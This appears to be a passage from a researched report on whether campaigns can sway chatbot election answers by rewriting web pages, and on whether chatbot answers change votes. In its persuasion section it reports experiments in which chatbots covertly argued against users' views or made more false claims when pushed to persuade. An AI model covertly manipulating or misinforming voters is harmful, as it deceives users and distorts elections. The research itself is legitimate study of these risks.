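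They also need something to compare the results with. If Kellan rewrites her housing page and leaves her page on roads alone, her staff can check whether citations of the housing page rose more. Martinez describes a company website that rewrote some pages for chatbots and then received 5.7 times as many visits from ChatGPT. Visits to the pages it hadn't touched had already grown 3.5 times, because more people were using ChatGPT.

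The staff should count answers in which the chatbot didn't search or cited nothing. In one of the studies Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT didn't search in 58% of its runs. If a report leaves those answers out, it could show Kellan with a large share of the citations when most voters would see none.

A good result in August also doesn't guarantee one in October, because the pages that chatbots cite change over time. Chen and Koudas compared which pages of a website ChatGPT cited most in different two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Gemini's citations were steadier, at 47% and 29%.

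Purvis can make the same changes. Martinez treats one benchmark as the main check on the field's early optimism. In that benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a reliable gain, and the gains shrank as more competing pages adopted the method. If Purvis publishes an equally clear page about building fees, Kellan may lose whatever lead she gained from her rewrite, though a resident who asks about housing will get a better comparison.

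## Does the work change what chatbots say?

Rewriting web pages can change which sources a chatbot cites and, to a small degree, how much of its answer is about a particular candidate. No study appears to have shown that this makes answers about candidates more favorable. The "immense amount of control" that Jordan Haines described to Marketplace may apply to only some parts of an answer.

A chatbot asked about housing in Harlow Bend might mention Ruth Kellan, cite her housing page, repeat her framing (for example, that her plan is about "homes for people who work here"), or describe her favorably and even recommend her. Any of these can happen without the rest. Kellan's page says her plan doesn't limit rents in existing buildings, so a chatbot could cite the page and tell a renter that she would do little about the rent. Her consultant could still report that answer as a mention and a citation.

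### Being mentioned

The most relevant experiment, *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026), measured how often a party came up in answers and how much of the text was about it. The researchers used questions and archived web pages from the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election for Japan's House of Representatives. For each question, they gave a model a fixed set of pages, with live search turned off, and recorded its answer. They then had an LLM rewrite one page to help a chosen party, returned it to the set and asked the question again.

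Two kinds of rewriting worked best. One reorganized the page so the main facts stood out. The other strengthened the page's argument, either by stressing how the party differed from its rivals or by answering objections.

| Party | Measure | Before | Gain from reorganizing | Gain from arguing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Democrats | Answers that mention the party | 85.9% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
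| US Democrats | Share of the words about parties | 54.4% | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| US Democrats | Answers that give the party the most words | 58.9% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Japan's three smallest parties | Answers that mention the party | 28.6% | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Japan's three smallest parties | Share of the words about parties | 3.7% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Japan's three smallest parties | Answers that give the party the most words | 2.3% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

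These gains are small. When Zhang and Xiao repeated their questions without changing any pages, the share of US answers that gave the Democrats the most words moved by up to 1.4 points, depending on the model. A seller could truthfully advertise a 1.2-point gain for Japan's smallest parties, from a base of 2.3%, as a 51% increase, but those parties would still get the most words in fewer than 4% of answers.

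Dale Purvis is probably more like those parties than like the Democrats, whom a chatbot will mention anyway. But even Japan's smallest parties get national news coverage, while Purvis gets coverage from one local newspaper.

Rewrites produced no reliable gain unless the rewriting model was told which party to help. Of the US pages, 92% mentioned both major parties. In Japan, about a quarter of one type of rewrite made without a chosen party strengthened the case for an opposing party. A campaign that persuades the Harlow Bend newspaper to tidy up its voter guide might therefore help Kellan and Purvis equally.

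Zhang and Xiao changed only one page at a time, out of about nine per question in the US tests. Visigent's plan for hundreds of pages might have a larger effect if a chatbot's search returned several of them at once. But the models tested were small and fairly old (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Gains were smallest on GPT-5 mini, which also refused more of the questions that asked for a judgment. If newer models are more cautious, rewritten pages may influence them less.

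None of the three measures distinguishes praise from criticism. For example, the sentence "Kellan's plan would do nothing for current renters" would raise Kellan's share of the words.

### Being cited

On 16 September 2026, the Center for Campaign Innovation, which urges conservative campaigns to use new technology, published the largest study of how chatbots describe US congressional candidates. The center's director, Eric Wilson, is a Republican strategist, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The study examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 House and Senate candidates in 80 races.

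Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers, EconoTimes reports. They made up 15% of the 24,555 citations, and regional press made up about 30%. The average answer had about six citations, one to a campaign's site and two to regional news outlets. Chatbots do use what campaigns publish, but the figures don't show how many of those citations the campaigns would have received without GEO.

The press has a much larger role in Evertune's figures. In its July tests, about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on election prompts were "earned" domains, mainly news outlets, compared with 41% across all the prompts Evertune ran that month. Evertune suggests that AI companies have tilted election answers toward trusted sources. That is possible, but ChatGPT may simply have found more news to cite, since most of Evertune's other prompts are about brands, which reporters cover far less than elections.

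| Source of the figures | What it covers | Campaigns' and parties' own sites | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Campaign Innovation, in EconoTimes | Chatbot answers about congressional candidates, 2026 | 15% | About 30%, regional press only |
| Evertune | ChatGPT on voter issues, the parties and Georgia's Senate race, July 2026 | Not reported | About 86%, including some other earned sites |
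| Zhang and Xiao | Four models with web search on which Japanese party to vote for, February 2026 | 25–44%, including other self-published sites | 46–61% |
| Zhang and Xiao | Google's ordinary results on the US presidential race, 2024 | 5%, including other self-published sites | About 51% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. A question about a party's positions naturally leads to the party's own site, while one about the top issues in a race leads to news stories. Kellan can expect her website to matter more for "What is Kellan's housing plan?" than for "Who would be a better mayor?"

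In Georgia, Evertune and the Democratic-aligned public relations firm Orchestra compared chatbots' answers about Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, and his Republican opponent, Representative Mike Collins. According to NOTUS, they wrote that "answer engines repeatedly return to Ossoff pages" because the pages were detailed and clearly labeled. But Ossoff has represented the whole state since 2021, so chatbots also had a longer statewide record to draw on for him. A comparison of two campaigns can't separate the effect of that record from the effect of his pages' design. NOTUS gives no citation counts for either candidate.

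Mike Gehrke's firm, GPS Impact, audited campaigns in New Jersey, Virginia and Tennessee in late 2025 and found that "simple steps could move the needle", Gehrke writes in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*. Campaigns that used several platforms also appeared in more answers, but they may have been bigger and better known to begin with. Gehrke has a financial interest in the findings because he sells advice on these steps.

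Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing a page and keeping everything else the same. The field began in 2023, when Aggarwal and colleagues found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%. Their main measures combine how many of the answer's words draw on a page with how early those words appear. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also used these measures. A page can score well on them by supplying an unflattering fact in the answer's first sentence.

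Later experiments found that changes to a whole page do more than changes to its wording. In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) found that adjusting properties such as a page's structure and content worked better than word-level editing on three AI search systems. Zhang and Xiao similarly found little benefit from making pages more fluent or more technical. *CITECHOICE* (2026) used an LLM to produce two versions of the same text, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists or tables, and checked that both kept the same content. It estimated the effect of the structured version at 4.55 percentage points. Of all these experiments, only Zhang and Xiao's used election questions.

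These results seem to conflict with Chen and Koudas's finding that FAQ blocks and structured data make no difference within a website. They differ partly because the experiments gave the model its pages, while Chen and Koudas studied chatbots that had to find them. Among pages that ChatGPT's search had ranked equally, those with more headings were somewhat more likely to be cited. But how often ChatGPT's searches returned a page, and how high they ranked it, explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. For the little-known software vendors, whose situation is closer to Purvis's, the figures were 30% and 10%, a gap that could be due to chance.

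Citations may not last, either. In the Japanese data, only 3–9% of the pages that a chatbot cited on a policy issue appeared on every day of the sample, which covered a week at most. The share was higher for websites, at 14–22%.

### Repeating the campaign's framing

The evidence on framing comes mostly from observing what chatbots already say. Orchestra and Evertune found that chatbots gave a coherent account of the Republicans' economic message, which combined producing more energy with cutting the cost of government, but a "fragmented" account of the Democrats' arguments. According to the study, chatbots are more likely to repeat a party's framing of an issue if it is consistent across the party's campaign material, official records and news coverage.

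The finding is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Orchestra's own side, though a public relations firm also benefits if Democrats conclude that they need a better message. The chatbots may also have accurately described a real difference between the parties. Republicans held the White House in 2026, so one administration set the party's economic message, while Democrats had no single leader to do so. Even if a consistent message does make chatbots' answers more coherent, a party builds that consistency through years of speeches, votes and news stories, which a campaign can't reproduce with a few pages in October.

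Individual phrases can make it into chatbot answers more easily, as Mary Peltola's slogan did in Alaska. The Center for Campaign Innovation also noted that answers citing a candidate's website could include the campaign's preferred framing, even though they weren't more favorable.

A chatbot's framing can help a candidate even when it includes no praise. A rater might well score "Kellan wants to let teachers and nurses live in the town where they work" as neutral, but it is almost certainly the sentence her campaign would have chosen. "Kellan wants four-story buildings on Mill Street" describes the same plan and would please Purvis more. Researchers could measure whether chatbots adopt a campaign's framing by putting a distinctive phrase on some candidates' pages and counting how often chatbots repeat it, but none of the experiments above did so.

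### Favorable descriptions and recommendations

In the Center for Campaign Innovation's study, answers that cited a candidate's own website did not get higher favorability scores than answers that didn't. The center promotes new campaign technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. Roughly 2,100 answers cited a campaign site and 1,700 didn't, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

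Campaign websites could still have a small or hidden benefit. Chatbots may rely on a campaign's site most when there is little other coverage, and answers about obscure candidates may be bland whatever the site contains. If so, a website could have improved those answers without raising them above the average. EconoTimes doesn't report how the center scored favorability, who did the scoring or how many points the scale had. A one-point difference might separate a neutral answer from a positive one on a five-point scale but would be negligible on a 100-point scale.

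When the center repeated a question about a candidate on the same chatbot, the favorability rating matched 66% of the time and otherwise differed by at least a point. A consultant who compares one answer from before a rewrite with one from after it will therefore see the rating change in about a third of cases, even if the rewrite had no effect. If rises and falls are equally common, the rating will rise for about one client in six.

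A stronger hint that online material can affect recommendations comes from Japan. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during an election campaign there. Changing a voter's policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 7 points at most for demographic details. All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers link this to the information the models could access, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC).

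If that is right, a party can get chatbots to recommend it more often by publishing material they can easily find. But Miyazaki and Hall did not change what was online, so they could not rule out other causes. The Danish researchers saw models favor a few parties even without searching the web, so training alone can produce a similar pattern.

A name can also affect a recommendation, whatever the page contains. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas had the models rank products from short factual profiles and told them that the brand names had been assigned at random and carried no information. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. Nobody appears to have tried this with candidates, but a model's existing associations with a governor or party could well outweigh a new issue page.

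How voters describe themselves also affects what chatbots say. In Zhang and Xiao's US tests, GPT-4o mini gave the Democrats 61.1% of the words about parties when the user was a Democrat and 49.5% when the user was a Republican. That 11.6-point gap is about five times the gain from the better rewriting methods for a Democratic user. On the other two models the gap was about 3 points, which is still larger than the gain from a rewrite.

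### Could chance explain a gain?

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot who would be best on housing in Harlow Bend, and 30 of 100 answers name Purvis. After the consultant rewrites his website, 40 of 100 name him. The gain is 10 points, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such a result, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points

A common rule is to allow about two standard errors either way, which gives a range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23, so chance could explain the whole improvement. With 1,000 answers each time and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the range narrows to a gain of 6 to 14 points, so something almost certainly changed.

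Detecting smaller gains takes many more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain like those in Zhang and Xiao's US tests, a consultant would need nearly 10,000 answers from before the rewrite and as many from after it. Few campaigns will collect that many, so most couldn't tell whether a rewrite had produced a gain that small.

Repeating one question also doesn't show how chatbots answer other questions. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from ten questions asked 100 times each, and Purvis gains 50 points on two of them and nothing on the other eight. His average gain of 10 points is quite precise for those ten questions, but voters will ask in hundreds of other ways, and the result depends heavily on which ten the consultant chose. If the ten are a random sample of voters' questions, the standard error is 6.7 points, the same as with only 100 answers.

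*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) therefore recommends deciding what to measure before collecting data, and calculating errors with results grouped by question, source and date. This can change the conclusions. When Zhang and Xiao grouped their results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons, the number of significant gains in their comparison of models fell from 24 to 18 out of 36.

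Testing many issues makes a false success more likely. If nothing has changed and a chatbot names a candidate about 35% of the time, a rise of 10 points or more between two sets of 100 answers will happen by chance on roughly 7% of issues. A consultant who tracks 20 separate issues therefore has about a three in four chance of seeing at least one such rise. This matters a good deal when the contract includes a success fee for a "category win".

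Even a rise too large to be chance may have nothing to do with the rewrite. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the research by States United, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, especially on election questions. Any campaign that compared January with March would have recorded a sharp fall in mentions, whatever it did to its website. News also affects what chatbots say. Fortune (2025) reports that the MIT researchers found that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024, chatbots associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and some of those associations shifted to Harris. If the Harlow Bend newspaper endorses Purvis a week after he rewrites his site, his consultant can't separate the two effects by comparing answers from before and after.

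### A test that would settle it

To test this convincingly, researchers would choose at random which candidates get the service, then ask the chatbots about all of the candidates on the same days. Model updates and national news would then affect candidates with and without it alike. Run for Something could do this fairly easily by drawing lots among the 300 or more candidates and organizations on CampSight's waiting list.

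If each group had 150 candidates, and the share of answers naming a candidate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across candidates, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The test would then detect a 10-point effect about four times out of five, but would usually miss a two-point effect. It should include only one candidate from each race, because a candidate who gains a larger share of an answer takes it from a rival.

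People outside the project should write the questions in advance, preferably from records of what voters ask, and test them in the apps that voters use. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that OpenAI's programming interface doesn't reproduce ChatGPT exactly. Each chatbot should also be tested separately. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes very little overlap between the pages that four AI search systems cited for the same prompt, so a gain in Gemini might not appear in ChatGPT.

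The researchers would record mentions, citations, framing and favorability separately. The people rating favorability shouldn't know which candidates received the service. They should rate answers from enough repeats of each question to average out the variation that the Center for Campaign Innovation found.

The test could randomize pages as well as candidates to learn which changes matter. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* proposes five versions of a page: the original, one with better headings, one with more evidence, one that matches the question more closely, and one with all three changes. Kellan could leave some issue pages alone and apply different versions to others. It would also be worth changing only the date on one page, in case the chatbots are responding to how recent a page looks.

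Zhang and Xiao kept their experiment offline because rewritten political pages could remain in caches and reach real voters after the researchers took them down. A lottery among candidates who already planned to publish accurate pages would avoid most of that risk. A consultancy has little reason to pay for a study that might show its service doesn't work. Run for Something has more reason to, since it wants its candidates to win and could spend their money on something else.

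## Can a chatbot's answer change votes?

A chatbot that researchers have told to argue for a candidate can change how some people intend to vote after several minutes of conversation. A campaign that rewrites web pages has much less influence over a chatbot, changing at most a sentence or citation in an answer meant to be neutral. No experiment appears to have tested whether such a change wins votes. Related experiments suggest it would win few, though those few could decide a very close race.

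### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Two studies from December 2025 provide much of the evidence on persuasion. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots promote a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and the researchers randomly assigned each a chatbot that supported one of the two. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with it over about six minutes, then rated the candidates again.

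*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the research, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

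Most people who moved on the scale did not change their vote. About one in 25 Americans and one in 10 Canadians and Poles reported a new voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The American figure seems to cover people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 of them switched to Harris and one in 35 to Trump. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, says a chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the other candidate without changing your view of your own.

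News stories often report that the chatbots were about four times as persuasive as political ads. That figure compares the 3.9-point result with ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, and it implies that an ad moves people about one point. By the same calculation, the pro-Trump chatbot was only about one and a half times as persuasive as an ad.

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered issues instead of candidates. The researchers had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100. Chatbots told to concentrate on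 facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use more facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. David Rand of Cornell, a senior author of both studies, thinks that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. In the *Nature* study, chatbots promoting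 right-leaning candidates made a larger number of inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning candidates in all three countries.

In the British conversations, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. If this held for ordinary answers, three more facts from Ruth Kellan's housing page would add about one point. But an ordinary answer would probably include facts from Dale Purvis's page as well.

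Since then, chatbots have also been more persuasive than skilled people. The human competitors in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

### From a persuasive conversation to an ordinary answer

Campaigns' efforts to influence chatbots probably don't work as well as Rand's chatbots did, though a listener could easily conclude otherwise because Marketplace described both in the same story. Mike Minogue's consultants could not have told ChatGPT to argue for him, however many pages they published.

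A shorter text could still have an effect. In the British study, conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people about seven points. However, the message argued for one side, whereas a chatbot comparing Kellan with Purvis would normally describe both plans. People also had a reason to read the message because they were taking part in a study.

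The best test of persuasion in everyday use is a field experiment from the summer of 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

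Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a ballot measure, quiet persuasion changed 1% of votes and the open conversation changed 21%. The 1% could be due to chance, since its margin of error ranges from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Even among those who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

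As with GEO, a few sentences appeared inside an otherwise normal answer. But these users had asked about something else, whereas a resident who asks about housing in Harlow Bend wants to hear about the candidates and may be undecided. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased web sources could have a larger effect than their instructions did.

The researchers also ran a smaller test that more closely resembles a voter asking a chatbot a question. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favorable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer on a subject people are already discussing therefore seems to change attitudes, though less than open argument does.

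AI search summaries can also shift attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of their slant. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on that support.

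| Experiment | What people saw | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view | 0.36 |
| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided AI summary on a search page | 0.25–0.27 |
| Velez and colleagues | A favorable account of social media, in a conversation about it | 0.17 |
| Velez and colleagues | Occasional arguments in ordinary conversations over eight weeks | 0.03 |

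None of these experiments involved a candidate, and Xu and colleagues measured attitudes right after people saw the page. They also compared slanted summaries with no summary at all, a much bigger difference than a campaign can hope to make. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support. Xu and colleagues cite older research on ordinary search, which found that a sponsored result in first place influenced what consumers later chose.

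A neutral answer can also change votes. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide based on Ballotpedia's data, which researchers tested with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024. People who used the guide chose candidates who better matched their policy views than people who used their preferred source of election information did. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, similarly reports that a chatbot based on California's official voter guide helped people answer detailed questions about ballot measures. Kellan could therefore gain votes by publishing her housing plan even if no chatbot takes her side, because some residents who already agree with her would find out that they do.

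Voters may also be less guarded with a chatbot that seems neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read a message about its possible political bias. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used the quietly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Voters would have more trouble noticing a campaign's influence on the web sources a chatbot uses, because the answer could look like any other and cite a real page.

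### Did chatbots hurt Tom Steyer?

Tom Steyer's defeat in California's primary for governor is the best-known example of chatbots supposedly costing a candidate votes. NOTUS said his sixth-place rankings in chatbots' answers contributed to the loss. It based this on the case study by Run for Something, which was launching CampSight that month.

Steyer's support in polls grew from 1% shortly before he entered the race in November 2025 to 19% shortly before the June primary, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis that the Miami Herald ran as *Ad nauseam* (2026). When the story appeared, he had received more than 1.9 million of about 9 million votes, or roughly 21%. He therefore did no worse than the polls suggested, and there is no obvious late loss of support to attribute to the chatbots.

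Steyer finished just over 200,000 votes behind Republican Steve Hilton, who took the second place on the November ballot. If 8% of the 9 million voters asked a chatbot about the elections, as in Pew's later national survey, chatbots would have had to turn 28% of those 720,000 people away from Steyer to account for the whole gap. If 15% of voters asked, chatbots would still have had to turn away 15% of those who did. Only about 4% of the Americans in the *Nature* study changed their voting intention after chatbots spent six minutes trying to persuade them. Voters probably switch more easily between several Democrats in a primary than between Harris and Trump, but the case study gives no evidence of switching on the scale required.

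Chatbots may have lost Steyer some votes, but his defeat had many other possible causes. Steyer pointed to attacks by corporations that spent tens of millions of dollars against him. A Democratic media buyer thought voters had tired of his ads and felt he was trying to buy their support. Others doubted that a billionaire who had invested in fossil fuels could convince people he cared about affordability. Democrat Xavier Becerra also led him 37% to 35% among strongly liberal voters in Berkeley's May poll.

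Run for Something's study examined the chatbots' answers but did not measure their effect on votes. To separate that effect from doubts voters already had, researchers would have needed to show the rankings to some voters, chosen at random, and compare their votes with those of voters who had not seen them.

Run for Something also told NOTUS that, for a while, chatbots left out the Democrat when people asked who was running for the US Senate in Mississippi. This is more concerning than a low ranking, because a voter who sees a candidate ranked sixth at least learns that the candidate exists.

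### An estimate for a race with one million voters

The votes a campaign gains can be estimated by multiplying the number of voters by three shares: the share who ask a chatbot about the race, the share of those who get an answer the campaign has altered in its favor, and the share of that group who switch because of it. Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, because the opponent loses one and the campaign's candidate gains one.

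| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask about the race | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Of those, voters who get an altered answer | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Of those, voters who switch | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |
| Number who switch | About 8 | 160 | 3,000 |
| Change in the margin | 15 votes | 320 votes | 6,000 votes |

These assumptions are illustrative, and some have more support than others. The shares of people who ask come from Pew's survey (3% for advice on choosing, 8% for any election information) and Caucus AI's (15%, for likely use). The middle and high switching rates are close to the results of the quiet persuasion experiment and the *Nature* study's American experiment. The shares of altered answers are guesses. Rewriting a page moved Zhang and Xiao's US measures by about two points at most, so even 5% may be too high for a well-known candidate.

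If the margin in this race were half a percentage point, it would be 5,000 votes. Only the high estimate would overturn it, and that estimate assumes that half of all relevant answers favor the campaign and are as persuasive as those of a chatbot told to argue for it. With the middle figures for how many people ask and how many answers are altered, nearly 16% of the people who saw an altered answer would have to switch to overturn the margin, compared with the one in 10 who switched in Canada and Poland.

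Including AI search summaries would increase the total. About 40% of likely voters had received election information from one, and using that figure instead of 8% in the middle estimate gives 800 switches and a 1,600-vote change in the margin. But many of those summaries would have been about polling places or deadlines, and the opponent can try to influence them too. If both campaigns do equally well, their gains roughly cancel out.

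GEO looks expensive even under the middle estimate. If the work cost $50,000, the top monthly price for Visigent's political consulting, each switched vote would cost about $310. Steyer, whose campaign became famous for its cost, spent about $114 for each vote he received. Under the high estimate, each switched vote would cost about $17, which helps explain why a campaign might take the risk.

Switching rates could be higher in small races. The *Nature* study found that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people less familiar with the topic. If 400 of Harlow Bend's 5,000 voters asked about the mayor's race, 20% of them got an altered answer and 10% of those switched candidates, the eight switched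 votes would move the margin by 16. Towns sometimes elect mayors by smaller margins.

### Would it decide a close race?

Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology, calls the 15% of voters who plan to consult chatbots "a decisive slice in close races" in a post that also recommends Caucus AI and CampSight. The 15% figure doesn't measure how many of those voters might change their vote. The think tank AEI, which has no such product to sell, writes in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that chatbots can shape attitudes in "measurable and durable ways", but its evidence includes the *Nature* study, in which the chatbots were instructed to persuade.

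Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to affect election results significantly in the near future, and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is a greater danger. Rand is also cautious. He says chatbots had "not a huge effect" in the US, though a larger one than ads, and points out that a chatbot can persuade people only if they choose to talk with it.

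Few chatbot conversations are about voting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations rather than people, so they are compatible with Pew's 8%. Someone who uses Claude for work every day might ask about a ballot just once.

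Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May, and predicted a record in November. Velez and colleagues think opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely on chatbots more, and they note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. A newspaper's endorsement or heavy rain on election day could also matter in a race decided by 300 votes.

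## When does informing a chatbot become manipulation?

A campaign that publishes accurate pages under its own name is doing ordinary campaign work, even if it writes them mainly for chatbots. This becomes manipulation when the campaign relies on false claims or on voters not knowing who is behind what they read. The distinction is hard to draw because a chatbot can repeat an honest page without telling voters that the campaign wrote it.

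### The case for the practice

Chatbots make mistakes that candidates are well placed to fix. Jordan Haines of Run for Something told Marketplace that chatbots often stated incorrectly that an office didn't exist, as they did with the Denver transit board. Chatbots also temporarily left the Democrat off the list of candidates in answers about Mississippi's US Senate race. Haines's colleague Amanda Litman told NOTUS that this was "not malicious censorship" and blamed a lack of well-structured information. Run for Something has a tool to promote, so it has an interest in that explanation, and the chatbots may instead have relied on training data from before the nomination. In either case, a clear, current page about the race would probably have helped.

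Chatbots' answers don't become neutral when candidates publish nothing. On healthcare, Google's AI passed over Jack Ciattarelli's own pages and used groups that had endorsed his opponent as sources. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026 and found that more than a third of the answers were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates, accusations of nepotism or financial scandals, according to The New York Times. A candidate has good reason to publish the facts if a chatbot invents a scandal about her, and few people would object if she wrote to a newspaper to correct the same error.

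Campaigns have always tried to shape what voters hear from others. They send press releases, ask supporters to write letters to the editor, and give reporters damaging research about opponents. Voters will also use chatbots no matter what campaigns do. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, told the Times, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, that he spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot. With Claude's help, he spent one hour on this one. Yamil Velez of Columbia asks critics to consider the alternative, since most people won't spend hours in a county clerk's office. If a voter has one hour, it seems better for the chatbot's answers to include what each candidate proposes.

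### The case against it

The comparison with press releases is imperfect because many voters treat chatbots as nonpartisan researchers. A reporter knows who sent a release and can decide what to print, and a reader of a campaign website knows to discount the praise. But Robert Siebelink, who filled out his California ballot with Claude, compared it to "some political expert that knew all of the research". If Claude repeats a campaign's sentence to him, he has less reason to discount it.

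Citations help only if people open them and the pages support the answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Meg Schwenzfeier, whose company Caucus AI sells chatbot tracking to campaigns, told Reuters that chatbots "speak very authoritatively" and can take in large amounts of unvetted information.

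In a worse case, which Mike Gehrke described in Campaigns and Elections, AI answers in one state cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source. Someone who sees the ad on television knows that it comes from one side, but a voter who gets its claim from a chatbot may not. Gehrke doesn't name the state or say whether the ad was accurate, and he uses the story to urge campaigns to publish more. The example is still troubling because an AI system can mislead voters about a source even when no one tries to manipulate it, and the opponent here may have done nothing except run an ad.

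Opponents also have trouble replying to a claim they can't see. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, writes in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that chatbot answers leave "no post to flag". If Dale Purvis puts a misleading claim about Ruth Kellan on a leaflet, Kellan can get a copy and answer it. If a chatbot repeats the claim to 50 residents of Harlow Bend, she may hear about it only when she knocks on their doors. Haines told WTOP that this already happens, and that voters who used to ask candidates about things that had gone viral now ask whether what ChatGPT said is true.

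### Three tests

Three questions help separate honest work from manipulation. Is the content true? Does the reader learn who wrote it? Would the reader object on learning how it reached the chatbot? Many people dislike any use of AI in politics, so a narrower version of the third question is whether the reader would trust the answer less after learning this.

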